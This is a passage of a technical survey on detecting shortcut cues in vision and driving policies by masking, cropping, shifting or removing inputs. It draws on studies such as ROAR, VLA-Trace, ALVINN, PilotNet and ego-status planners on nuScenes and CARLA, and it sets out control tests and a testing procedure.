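Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour, the accuracy of a network trained on normal images fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images. This is the main argument for their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which trains new networks after each removal.

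A strange image can also push a network towards particular answers. Jain and colleagues blacked out square patches of photographs and gave them to a common convolutional network, ResNet. Its answers drifted towards a few classes, such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. This happened even when they first removed the patches that seemed least important, and filling the patches with average or random colours worked little better than black. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the answers were mostly unrelated to the photograph. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

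Missingness bias is hardest to notice when it pushes a network toward the answer the tester expects. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as containing a tumour. When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the network changes its answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The same could happen in the brake-light test. The driver's usual output is not to brake, so a patch that only made the network less responsive would also stop it from braking and seem to confirm the shortcut.

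A tester can check for this before testing any particular cue. For classifiers, researchers compare how often the network gives each answer on masked and on clean images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{masked}}(\text{class}) \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}}(\text{class})\big).$$

Because the masks are random, they should make the network less accurate without favouring any one answer. One could compare a steering network's distributions of steering angles in the same way. If random patches make the car pull to the left, a pull to the left when the patch covers a lamp is weak evidence that the network relies on the lamp.

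Researchers disagree about whether retraining is necessary. Jain and colleagues agree that it helps convolutional networks. After training with half of the patches missing, their ResNet was much less affected by further removals. But a vision transformer from which they simply dropped the patches behaved about the same with or without such training, so they argue that the original transformer can be tested directly. This would avoid ROAR's most awkward feature, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, that the retrained network is different from the one under investigation. Blacking out patches affected the transformer more than dropping them did, but still less than it affected the ResNet.

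Sridhar and colleagues go further and argue that the bias is often superficial. Without changing the network, they apply a linear correction, $Wz + b$, to its output scores $z$, fitted so that the corrected answer on a masked image matches the original answer on the clean one. In their medical tests, this was often as good as more demanding remedies. Anyone looking for shortcuts would have to fit the correction on random masks, because a correction fitted on images with the brake light covered would learn to undo the effect the tester wants to measure. All three studies tested classifiers, not policies in closed loop.

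### VLA-Trace as a worked case

In closed-loop tests for *VLA-Trace*, Shi and colleagues masked parts of the simulated camera images throughout each trial without changing the instruction or the network's weights. The results depend heavily on what fills the masked region. One fill was an estimated background colour, which removes the object's appearance and much of its outline. A black fill can leave a silhouette, and a mosaic leaves a coarse impression of shape and position.

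The table gives success rates in per cent on LIBERO-10, ten mostly two-step tasks from the LIBERO set. "Scene" means everything except the robot and the task's objects.

| Policy | No mask | Robot, background colour | Robot, black | Robot, mosaic | Scene, black | Scene, mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.0 | 3.4 | 30.2 | 39.2 | 41.0 | 57.8 |
| OpenVLA | 54.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 26.3 | 48.0 |
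| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8 | 66.8 | 79.0 | 84.4 | 73.8 | 84.6 |
| X-VLA | 96.0 | 43.3 | 83.4 | 96.2 | 89.0 | 89.4 |

A tester who looked only at the background-colour column would conclude that X-VLA loses more than half of its success when it can't see the robot, while the mosaic column would suggest that it doesn't need to see the robot at all. X-VLA may need only the arm's rough position, which mosaic preserves. The difference could also arise because one kind of edited image is less like the policy's training images than the other.

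The result for OpenVLA is much firmer. Its score fell to nearly zero with every fill over the robot, but mosaic over the scene lowered it by only about 6 points, so mosaic alone doesn't make it fail. OpenVLA evidently depends on seeing the robot. This isn't necessarily a shortcut, because the policy receives only images and an instruction and has no other way to know where its arm is. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that also receives measurements of the robot's own state, lost at most 28 points. The extra input may explain the smaller loss, but the variant also produces its actions differently.

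Shi and colleagues infer from the scene masks that the policies exploit the wider layout of the scene. The black mask lowered success by 34 points for π0.5 and 28 for OpenVLA, while the mosaic mask lowered it by 17 and 6. Mosaic keeps much of the layout, so the smaller drops fit their explanation, but they would also fit a bad reaction to a largely black image. For X-VLA, the individual tasks are more informative than the average. Almost all of its 7-point average drop under the black mask comes from one task, putting a book in the back compartment of a caddy, where success fell from 96 to 36 per cent. Mosaic lowered success on the same task to 34 per cent. Because two quite different fills both sharply reduced success on this task, something in its scene deserves a closer look, though the task may legitimately require it.

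Lost information alone can't explain some of the results. On LIBERO-Object, a set of simpler tasks in which the robot puts groceries in a basket, OpenVLA succeeded in 70 per cent of trials without a mask and 72 per cent with the gripper masked in black, but only 3.7 per cent with the gripper masked in mosaic. π0.5 succeeded more often when background colour hid the whole robot, including the gripper (26.4 per cent), than when it hid only the gripper (3.2 per cent). Seeing an arm without a gripper may mislead the policy more than seeing no arm at all.

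Shi and colleagues also withheld whole channels inside the networks by adding $-\infty$ to chosen attention scores before the network turned them into weights, which makes those weights zero. When they cut off the image from the part of π0.5 that generates actions, its average success over four sets of tasks fell from 96.9 to 1.0 per cent. Cutting off the words of the instruction lowered success by only 1.3 points, which shows that the procedure doesn't wreck the policy by itself.

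In the same experiments, much of the apparent dependence on language was a dependence on formatting. On LIBERO-10, where the unmasked success rate was 93.5 per cent in this set of runs, cutting off all the text lowered it to 39.0. Cutting off only the instruction's words lowered it to 86.0, while cutting off only a start marker and a line break, which have no meaning for the task, lowered it to 57.5. Here too, removing more did less harm. When Shi and colleagues blocked the exchange between image and text while the network was building its internal representation, success fell to zero, but when they also hid the text from the action generator, it rose to 71.5 per cent. The fall to zero therefore doesn't show that these tasks require the exchange. Shi and colleagues caution against equating failures under such interventions with the failures a policy would have in natural conditions.

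### Controls

As with saliency maps, the simplest control is an equally large patch over an irrelevant region. Suppose a policy completes 90 of 100 trips with no patch, 50 with a patch over the lamp and 80 with an equal patch over the empty passenger side. Of the 40 trips lost when the lamp is covered, about 10 can be attributed to having any patch at all and roughly 30 to hiding the lamp.

The control patch should also have the same shape as the patch over the input being tested. Song and colleagues removed parts of bird photographs at random and retrained a classifier each time. With half of each image gone, accuracy was 71 per cent when the missing pixels were scattered and 28 per cent when they formed a single rectangle, because removing scattered pixels leaves neighbouring pixels that show nearly the same thing. Removing scattered pixels would therefore be a poor control for covering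 a dashboard with a solid patch.

Using at least two fills guards against the kind of disagreement seen in *VLA-Trace*. The fills should have different weaknesses, so two shades of grey would be nearly redundant. A flat colour and a reconstructed background are a better pair, because the flat colour looks unnatural, while the background looks natural but may contain something invented.

If the control patch does almost as much damage as the patch over the cue, the test can't distinguish their effects, and the policy needs training with masked inputs. Jain and colleagues had this problem when they removed the regions that a saliency method rated most important to their ResNet. The network's predictions changed about as fast when they removed random regions instead. After they trained the network with random patches missing, removing the highly rated regions did more damage than removing random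 ones, as it should. The same training can make masks familiar to a control policy, but it produces a new policy, and hiding the lamp half of the time during training may have weakened the shortcut. Even if the new policy passes the test, the original may still rely on the shortcut.

### A procedure to follow

For a suspected cue in a policy that someone has already trained, the steps could be:

1. Write down the suspicion in the fixed form that Atrey and colleagues recommend.
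2. Choose situations in which the removal changes something. For the brake light, these include stops with the lamp lit as well as pedestrians ahead of a car with the lamp dark.
3. If it is possible to stage a scene in which the cue and the intended signal call for different actions, run that re-pairing test first.
4. Otherwise, choose two fills with different weaknesses and a control region that matches the cue's region in size and shape. Look at the edited images to check that the cue is gone, the intended signal is intact and the outline gives nothing away.
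5. Run the policy in closed loop from the same starting conditions with no mask, with the cue masked and with the control region masked, using both fills and enough trials to rule out chance. Record what the policy does as well as whether it succeeds, and keep the results for each task separate.
6. If the control mask also does serious damage, train a version of the policy with random masks and repeat the test on it. Report the results for both versions.
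7. Train several policies without the input, from different random starting points, and test them in closed loop too. Then find the matching cell in the table of outcomes.

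## Cropping and masking the image of a steering network

Steering networks suit this kind of testing because a tester can cut, cover or shift the input image and compare the network's steering direction before and after. The experiments go back to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to drive a converted Chevrolet van.

### ALVINN and the grass beside the highway

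The network that Pomerleau introduced in *ALVINN* in 1988 steered using low-resolution sensor data. It received a 30 by 32 grid of brightness values from a video camera and an 8 by 32 grid from a laser range finder, which showed how close objects were. One more input recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units representing different turns, from sharp left to sharp right. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, the network steered a van along a 400-metre path through woodland at half a metre per second.

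In an early input ablation, Pomerleau also replaced the range finder's readings with a constant image that showed no obstacles. As far as he could tell, the van drove no worse, so the network could follow this path without detecting what was beside it through the range finder. But "no obstacles" is an ordinary reading, so we can learn little from the test about places where the van has to avoid something. Pomerleau expected the range finder to matter much more off the road.

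The hidden units learned different features depending on the roads in the training images. When every road had the same width, a typical unit responded to a whole road shape in one, two or three positions and favoured the turns that suited those positions. When the width varied, a typical unit responded to a single edge. An edge in a given place could belong to a narrow road or a wide one, so the unit favoured a broad range of turns. The network needed another unit that responded to the opposite edge to narrow that range. Pomerleau saw this flexibility as an advantage because no programmer had to choose the features. However, the network could also learn to use anything that happened to accompany the right turn on the training road.

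By 1990 Pomerleau had reduced the network to a single 30 by 32 grid and five hidden units, and it could learn from live images in about five minutes while a person drove. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that learned on a dirt road with a ditch on its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other. The road was hard to tell from its surroundings, so the network had developed only weak detectors for it and relied mostly on the ditch, which was now on the left. Turning the van round was in effect a re-pairing test, because it kept both the road and the ditch but changed their arrangement. The van still stayed on the road, so the network had also learned to use something other than the ditch.

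Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes a similar problem on a highway. The network had trained on less than two miles of road with a grassy median on the left, which appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The further left the van was, the larger the triangle and the more the van needed to steer right. The network gave large weights to the pixels in the upper corners and mostly ignored the middle and bottom of the image.

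Pomerleau tested the network on 180 images, 32 of which showed a guardrail where the grass would have been. The average steering error on those 32 was more than twice the average for the whole set, which means it was at least two and a half times the average for the other 148. On the road, the network drove for about four miles on a stretch without guardrails, then came to a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge. The van swerved sharply and the safety driver had to take over.

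A guardrail hides the grass but also puts a bright shape where the network had always received a dark one, so steering errors could come from the new shape as well as from the missing grass. Better evidence comes from a second network. Pomerleau trained it on the same images, but on three out of four presentations he recoloured one patch or added a new one, usually towards the upper corners, and he varied the patch each time. This network gave the corners little weight and mainly used the line at the left edge of the lane. Its error on the guardrail images was not significantly different from its error on the whole set, so those images contained enough information for steering. It crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the road's width disrupted its steering.

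When Pomerleau instead added ordinary random noise to every pixel during training, the networks steered worse, especially on the guardrail images. The noise hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible, so the networks relied more on the grass, which was the less reliable cue. He also doubted that driving further during training would have solved the problem. The grass is a good guide over many miles of highway, so a network can lower its total error by using it, even if it makes large errors on the occasional bridge.

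In his thesis, Pomerleau also considers removing the connections from parts of the image that the network should ignore, which is close to cropping. He objects that it is hard to know before training exactly where irrelevant features will appear, because their position depends on the camera and the road. His own method also assumed that the edges of the scene are less reliable than the centre, but the network learned which features to ignore.

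A popular version of this story appears in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 reprint of an article from Nature. It describes a self-driving military Humvee that suddenly swerved at a bridge because the network had been using grassy roadsides as a guide. The thesis supports the main points (the bridge, the swerve, the driver's intervention and the reliance on grass), but it places the event on a four-lane divided highway. In the article, Pomerleau was training the system on city streets.

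### Shifting parts of PilotNet's image

By 2017 NVIDIA had a much larger steering network, PilotNet, driving on real roads. It received one camera image at a time and output $1/r$, where $r$ is the radius of the turn, so zero meant straight ahead. Five convolutional layers processed the image, and three fully connected layers turned the result into a steering command. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) investigated which objects in the image determined that command.

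Their method looks for places where the convolutional layers are all active. Each layer produces many feature maps, grids that show where in the image a particular pattern occurs. Averaging the maps in layer $l$ gives a single grid, $A_l$. The method starts at the deepest layer, enlarges its grid to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the image:

$$M_5 = A_5, \qquad M_l = A_l \cdot \text{enlarge}(M_{l+1}).$$

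Because the grids are multiplied together, a place that is inactive in any layer drops out. The early layers provide sharp outlines, and the deep layers roughly select which ones to keep. On city streets, the result highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars but not a nearly horizontal line from a crosswalk. Where there were no lane lines, it highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge of the road.

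The calculation leaves out the three fully connected layers, so a highlighted object could in principle have no effect on the steering. Bojarski and colleagues therefore tested whether the highlighted objects controlled it. They selected the pixels above a brightness threshold on the map and extended the selection by 30 pixels in every direction. They then made three kinds of altered image from each original by shifting the selected pixels, all the other pixels, or the whole image left or right by the same distance.

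In a sample of 200 images, shifting the selected pixels changed the median steering command in proportion to the size of the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. Unlike masking, shifting lets researchers predict the direction and size of the response and compare it with the response to shifting the whole image.

However, the selection included a 30-pixel margin on each side of a lane line, making a strip more than 60 pixels wide, so the test can't separate the effect of the line from the effect of the road around it. None of the three conditions shifted an equally large region chosen without regard to the map. A median over 200 images can also hide a few in which the background matters a great deal, and those images could be the dangerous ones.

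The bigger limitation for finding shortcuts is that the selected pixels would include a spurious cue. Bojarski and colleagues note that the network uses roadside grass much as a human driver would, which is reasonable on an unmarked country road. But ALVINN also used grass, and it would have passed this test until it reached the bridge. The test confirms that the map shows what the network responds to. Testing whether PilotNet depends on grass when it has something better would require shifting the grass on a road with clear lane lines and leaving the lines in place.

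### Masking one attended region at a time

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested smaller regions separately. They trained steering networks on about 16 hours of real driving, mostly on highways in clear daytime weather. Each network turned an 80-by-160-pixel image into a 10-by-20 grid of cells, with 64 numbers describing each cell. It then gave each cell $i$ an attention weight $\alpha_i$, with the 200 weights summing to 1, and multiplied the cell's numbers by that weight before computing the steering. A cell with a weight near zero therefore had almost no direct influence on the steering.

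The weights form a heat map, which Kim and Canny compare to human peripheral vision. The network may attend to trees and bushes in a part of the image where road signs often appear, and only later layers determine whether there is anything there that matters. They therefore added a second stage:

1. Scatter 500 points over the image, with more of them where attention is high.
2. Group points that lie close together, in the image and across successive frames, and discard isolated ones.
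3. Draw the smallest convex outline around each group.
4. Set all the pixels inside one outline to zero and run the network again.
5. Keep the region on the map if masking it has an effect, and remove it if not.

Kim and Canny call the regions they removed spurious because those regions attract attention but don't influence the steering. This is almost the reverse of the word's meaning in "spurious cue", which is a cue that influences the steering but shouldn't. A patch of roadside grass that controlled the steering would stay on the attention map, so the number of regions removed would measure how cluttered the map was, not how many shortcuts the network had learned.

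Kim and Canny describe the effect of masking a region both as a change in the network's output and as a loss of accuracy, but these can differ. Suppose the human steered 2 degrees left, and the network steers 5 degrees left because of a bright billboard. If masking the billboard makes the network steer 2 degrees left, the output has changed by 3 degrees but the accuracy has improved. A rule that keeps only regions whose removal lowers accuracy would discard the billboard, which is the region to investigate. A tester looking for shortcuts should record the size and direction of the change in steering, and separately compare the network's steering with the human's.

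They also describe the mask in two ways, as setting pixels to zero and as setting attention weights to zero. Blackening pixels changes the descriptions of the affected cells and, because the attention weights must add up to 1, can also shift attention to other parts of the image. Setting the weights to zero avoids the black shape, but neighbouring cells may still carry some information about the masked region. With either method, redundancy is a problem when the tester masks regions one by one. If the network can steer by either lane line, the procedure could remove both from the map.

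### Seven networks on an indoor track

The tests with PilotNet's shifted images and Kim and Canny's masked images were all open-loop. *A controlled investigation of behaviorally-cloned deep neural network behaviors* (Teti, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) combined a test on images with driving, on a much smaller scale. It used a toy vehicle with a camera on an L-shaped foam track measuring about 3.6 by 2.3 metres. Several people drove the vehicle around the track, producing about 250,000 frames. Seven kinds of network then learned to copy the drivers' choices of left, right, forward or backward. They ranged from a simple fully connected network to image classifiers such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and a 26-layer version of ResNet.

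Each network drove 40 trials, ten from each of four starting positions, with half of the trials in brighter light than in training and half in dimmer light. AlexNet, using single colour frames, completed all 40 laps even though its validation loss was among the worst, which is further evidence that open-loop error can be a poor measure of driving ability. Most networks drove worse when they also received the two previous frames. Teti and colleagues attribute this to the more complex input, but the networks may also have been copying past actions.

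Teti and colleagues tested what the networks responded to by changing one pixel at a time, setting bright pixels to black and dark ones to full brightness. They measured how much the network's four outputs changed and made a heat map of the results for each of 50 images. For most of the convolutional networks, the important pixels were on the floor ahead or along the bottom of the track's walls. ResNet-26 often responded to the pink colour of the walls at the turns, a feature peculiar to this track. The smallest convolutional network, which had two convolutional layers, responded more to objects outside the track and to the room's skirting board.

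Pixel flipping is a very small ablation. No single flip changed the action of the fully connected network, which was the worst driver, while about 2 per cent of flips changed the action in AlexNet and VGG-16, the two best drivers. Low sensitivity to single pixels therefore does not show that a network has learned the right thing. A single flip can also understate the importance of a large coloured area such as a wall. The location of the sensitive pixels is more useful than their number, and the pink walls clearly belong on a list of suspected cues.

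Teti and colleagues then made the task harder, giving each network the type of input that had worked best for it. They rearranged the room, changed the track to an oval, put up to four unfamiliar objects on it, and used a different vehicle of the same model. AlexNet completed 22 of 40 laps, down from all 40. VGG-16 completed 18 and ResNet-26 completed 10. With so few trials, the difference between 22 and 18 could easily be chance, but ResNet-26 was probably worse than AlexNet.

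The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pink walls on ResNet-26. Teti and colleagues mainly suspect its final pooling layer, which averages each feature over the whole image and so discards much of the information about where things are. AlexNet's drop in performance is just as hard to interpret. If it had learned to turn when it saw a particular piece of furniture, rearranging the room would expose that. But it hadn't been trained to drive around obstacles, so it could have hit one without relying on a shortcut. The new curves and the new vehicle could each have made it fail some laps too. Separating these causes would take further sets of trials, each changing only one thing, such as the room or the track. For ResNet-26, the most direct test would be to cover the pink walls with another colour and change nothing else.

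Teti and colleagues also cropped the images for all the networks, removing the top 110 of the 240 rows before training. This presumably hid much of the room, but some of it remained, since the smallest convolutional network still responded to objects beyond the track. Without networks trained on uncropped images for comparison, the study can't show what the crop prevented or whether it removed anything useful.

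### A crop test at the horizon

To test the effect of a crop, researchers can train three policies on the same recordings. The first receives the full image, the second only the part below the horizon, and the third only the part above it. Painting the missing part a uniform colour in both training and testing keeps the images the same size. Each policy then drives in closed loop on the road where the recordings were made and on a similar road with different surroundings.

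The area above the horizon may contain shortcuts for a steering network. On a road seen in training, the skyline can reveal where the car is and which way it is pointing. Altering training images can also add false cues there. Bojarski and colleagues trained PilotNet partly on images altered to simulate a car that had drifted from the centre of its lane, each paired with a command to steer back. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that this distorted objects above the ground plane. A network could in theory learn to turn left when a building leans a certain way, although buildings on a real road never lean like that.

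These are the main patterns to expect, where "both" means the training road and the new one:

| Full image | Only below the horizon | Only above the horizon | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives both | Drives both | Fails on both | The view of the road is enough. |
| Drives only the training road | Drives both | Drives only the training road | The full-image policy relies on familiar scenery. |
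| Drives both | Fails in fast bends or on hills | Fails on both | The crop has removed useful distant road. |
| Drives both | Fails on both | Drives both | Something above the horizon follows the road. |
| Drives only the training road | Drives only the training road | Fails on both | Any shortcut is probably below the horizon. |

If the network can steer from the view of the road alone, cropping out the upper part of the image does no harm on the roads tested, but this doesn't show that the crop helps. The upper part might still be needed for something the test didn't include, such as traffic lights, which are often above the horizon. A crop that suits a steering policy could therefore be dangerous for one that also brakes.

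The pattern for familiar scenery is convincing because it combines the results of all three policies. The policy that receives only the upper part can drive the training road, so the scenery contains enough information for that road. The policy without the upper part can drive the new road, so that road isn't simply too difficult. If the upper-part policy failed on both roads, the case would be weaker, since the full-image policy might have failed on the new road merely because unfamiliar buildings disturbed it. With the leaning-building cue, a policy that received only the upper part would predict the steering commands well for the altered training images but fail on both real roads.

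Losing distant road is the easiest of these results to mistake for something else, because a tester might conclude that the policy needed the scenery. On flat ground with a level camera, a point on the road at distance $d$ appears below the horizon by

$$y = \frac{f h}{d}$$

pixels, where $h$ is the height of the camera and $f$ is its focal length in pixels. Take a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 500 pixels. The road 10 metres ahead is 75 pixels below the horizon, but at 50 metres it is only 15 pixels below, and at 100 metres it is 7.5. Everything from 50 metres to the limit of sight fits into those 15 rows. If someone cuts the image 15 rows too low to be on the safe side, a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour has only two seconds' view of the road.

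The horizon also moves in the image, rising by about 9 pixels when braking tips the camera forward by one degree and dropping by the same amount when the camera tips back by one degree. A fixed crop that keeps the scenery out even when the camera tips back would normally remove all the road beyond about 85 metres. On a hill, the road ahead can rise above the flat-ground horizon line. To check whether the crop removes road the policy needs, the tester can raise the crop line by a few rows or repeat the fast bends at a lower speed. If either change stops the failures, the policy probably needed to see further ahead.

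A line of street lamps or the lights on a tunnel ceiling are above the horizon but follow the road, so they can be a good guide for steering. On a snow-covered road, they may be the best one available. Whether a policy should use them depends on where the car will drive. Tests on two roads with the same kind of lamps aren't enough to decide this, so the next trial should be on a road without lamps.

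If the policy given the full image and the policy given only the lower part both fail on the new road, the tester should look for cues beside the road, such as ALVINN's grass. This crop would not have removed the grass, even though it was in the upper corner of the image, because grass on level ground is always below the horizon. Cropping the sides might have removed it, but when a car drifts towards one edge of its lane, the sides may contain the lane line it needs to find its way back.

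Of the three policies trained for the comparison, only the full-image policy might be in use. A version of the PilotNet test can directly check its reliance on the upper part of the image by shifting only what is above the horizon, only what is below it, or everything. Suppose that shifting the whole image by 10 pixels changes the steering by 2 degrees. If shifting the lower part alone changes it by 1.9 degrees and the upper part alone by 0.1, the policy is steering almost entirely by the road. If the lower part changes it by 0.8 degrees and the upper part by 1.2, the scenery has more influence than the road, even if the policy has never left its lane.

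## Removing a whole input: cameras, vehicle state and instructions

Many policies have several inputs. A self-driving car may receive camera images, its own speed and a route to follow, and a robot arm may receive images, the positions of its joints and a written instruction. A tester can remove one of these inputs completely. The tester then doesn't have to choose a region to mask, and no mask outline can reveal information to the policy, but the other inputs may make up for the missing one.

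Cameras and instructions carry the signal the policy is meant to use, so it is worrying if the policy performs almost as well without them. The reverse applies when a tester blacks out a brake light. The policy shouldn't need the light, so a drop in performance is bad news.

### Planning from the car's own motion

nuScenes is a public collection of about 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. Researchers often use it to test planners, which are policies that output the path a car should take over the next few seconds. The test is open-loop and usually covers three seconds. It measures the average distance between the planned positions and the ones the human driver reached, and how often a car on the planned path would overlap with another vehicle or a pedestrian in the recording.

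*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduces AD-MLP, a planner with no cameras or laser scanner. Its 21 input numbers gave the car's position and heading in the last four frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. A network with two hidden layers turned these numbers into a path. AD-MLP's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD-Base, a far more complex planner that processes camera images. AD-MLP's collision rate was slightly worse, at 0.19 per cent against 0.14.

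That difference in collisions amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision check was also crude. It divided the ground into half-metre squares and found collisions in about 2 per cent of the human drivers' paths, although none of the drivers had hit anything. Zhai and colleagues also list an error of 1.03 metres for UniAD, another planner that uses cameras, but this figure may not be directly comparable. According to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), the published code for VAD computes both measures differently from the code for UniAD.

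Zhai and colleagues added the inputs in stages to see which mattered. With only past positions and headings, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration lowered it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. The command reveals part of the answer because researchers derive it from where the car goes later in the recording. It is "left" or "right" if the car moves more than two metres sideways within the next three seconds. This is common practice on nuScenes, and VAD receives the command too. Even without it, AD-MLP was slightly ahead of VAD-Base.

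The objection to the past positions is that a human driver produced them, whereas a planner controlling a car would have only its own past positions to use. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore trained a version without them, Ego-MLP, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They scored it and several other planners with the same code, and added a new measure, the percentage of planned paths that hit the edge of the road. In the table, "vehicle state" means measurements such as velocity, acceleration and turning. The collision rates differ from those above because Li and colleagues checked for collisions on a finer grid.

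| Planner | Cameras | Vehicle state | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge hit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD-Base | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD-Base | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| Straight ahead at current speed | No | Speed only | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

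The last row is a fixed rule with no learning, and its average error was lower than that of either camera-based planner without the vehicle state. This is possible because the car is driving straight in 73.9 per cent of the data, and in those cases keeping the current speed and direction is nearly always a good prediction of what the human did.

Knowing the car's exact speed also lowers the measured error more than anything else does. At 10 metres a second, a car covers 30 metres in three seconds. If a planner estimates that speed from images and is 5 per cent off, its final position is wrong by 1.5 metres, even if it has chosen the right lane. Giving the planner the speed directly removes this error from every frame, whereas missing a pedestrian increases the error in only a few.

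So we can't tell from the benchmark whether a planner makes good use of its cameras. The new road-edge measure helps a little, since it separates UniAD from Ego-MLP. But VAD-Base without the vehicle state did worse on it than Ego-MLP, which had no view of the road. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP an "impractical toy" and never proposed using it to drive.

### Blanking the cameras of a trained planner

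Ego-MLP had no cameras, so its score shows that a planner can do well on this test without them, but not whether planners with cameras ignore the images. To find out, Li and colleagues took the developers' trained VAD-Base model and disturbed one input at a time.

| Change to VAD-Base's input | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge hit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
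| Fog added to the images | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.78 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed multiplied by 0.5 | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed multiplied by 1.5 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

With blank images, VAD-Base's object detection failed completely, but its planned paths hardly changed. It still did better on all three measures than the version in the previous table that had working cameras but no vehicle state.

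The errors from a false speed are much larger, but they need a more careful reading. Every planner has to use the car's speed, because it largely determines where the car can be a second later. A wrong speed also contradicts the other inputs, while a blank image only withholds information. A closer counterpart would be to show the planner images from a different street. What does count against VAD-Base is that the images didn't correct the false reading. With the speed set to zero, its cameras showed the car moving through the street, yet it planned to stay almost exactly where it was. The size of the errors also fits a planner that mostly extends the reported speed into the future, since setting the speed to zero did about twice as much damage as halving it. (The low road-edge figure in that row is no achievement, because a stationary car doesn't hit the kerb.)

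VAD-Base may have made some use of its images. Blanking them raised the collision rate by 0.21 percentage points, or about ten samples in a test set of the size Zhai and colleagues reported. Simulated snow, fog, glare and rain each lowered the rate by up to 0.07 points, which suggests that chance alone causes changes smaller than 0.21 points. If the ten extra collisions are not due to chance, they may have occurred in situations where safe driving depended most on the images.

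Li and colleagues found a similar problem with turns. They trained a simple camera-based planner of their own, without the vehicle state, and a second version that also had to learn a map of the road. The map version had a higher collision rate overall (0.89 per cent against 0.59 per cent). Its rate was much lower on turns (0.78 per cent against 2.25 per cent) but higher on straight roads (0.91 per cent against 0.40 per cent), and turns make up only about 13 per cent of the test. If turns made up half of the test, the map version would have the lower overall rate, at about 0.85 per cent against 1.3 per cent.

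They suggest that the network also learns to rely mainly on the vehicle state during training. When they gave it to their own planner, training converged much faster, and the network's internal representation of the scene became most active around the car and often behind it, instead of on the road ahead. This fits Hermann and colleagues' account of availability, because a speed reading is far easier to use than a street scene.

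A closed-loop test should expose the weakness of a planner without cameras. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, the camera-free planner AD-MLP successfully completed only 1 per cent of its test drives. TCP, which uses a camera, completed 10 per cent, so a camera alone did not guarantee success.

AD-MLP also had the highest open-loop error on this benchmark, where the driving is more varied than in nuScenes. *DriveE2E* argues from this result that open-loop tests are still useful if the situations are complex enough. That seems right, since a planner gains less by driving straight on in a harder test, but ranking a planner with no cameras last is a minimum requirement for a driving test. Aich and colleagues found that open-loop error is still a poor guide when all the planners have cameras.

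### Steering towards the next point on the map

The route is another input that can look harmless. In the CARLA simulator, many planners receive it as a series of target points, which are map positions in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, suspected that planners were using these points as a shortcut, because most planners stayed on course over routes of about 1.5 kilometres. Their steering errors should have compounded over that distance, since they had learned from fixed recordings without the shifted images that developers often use to teach recovery from such errors.

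Jaeger and colleagues trained three versions of one such planner, TransFuser. The first received target points. The second received commands such as "follow the lane" or "turn right", which don't indicate where the middle of the lane is. The third also received commands, but was trained with shifted and rotated images. Each version drove in two towns that were not in its training data, and each figure averages three training runs with three tests per run.

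| Route input | Route completed (%) | Deviations per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 56 | 0.86 | 32 |
| Commands, with shifted training images | 54 | 0.99 | 35 |
| Target points | 84 | 0.00 | 39 |

A deviation means the car took a wrong turn or ended up more than 30 metres from its lane. The driving scores are too close to tell apart, given how much they varied between training runs, but the difference in route completion is large. The target points evidently helped the planner stay on the road.

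To find out what, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane and looked at the path it planned next. In both TransFuser and another planner, LAV, the path bent towards the nearest target point. The expert always drives through these points in the recordings, so heading for the next one predicts the expert's path well. It also brings a drifting car back to the middle of its lane every 30 metres or so, before the errors can build up.

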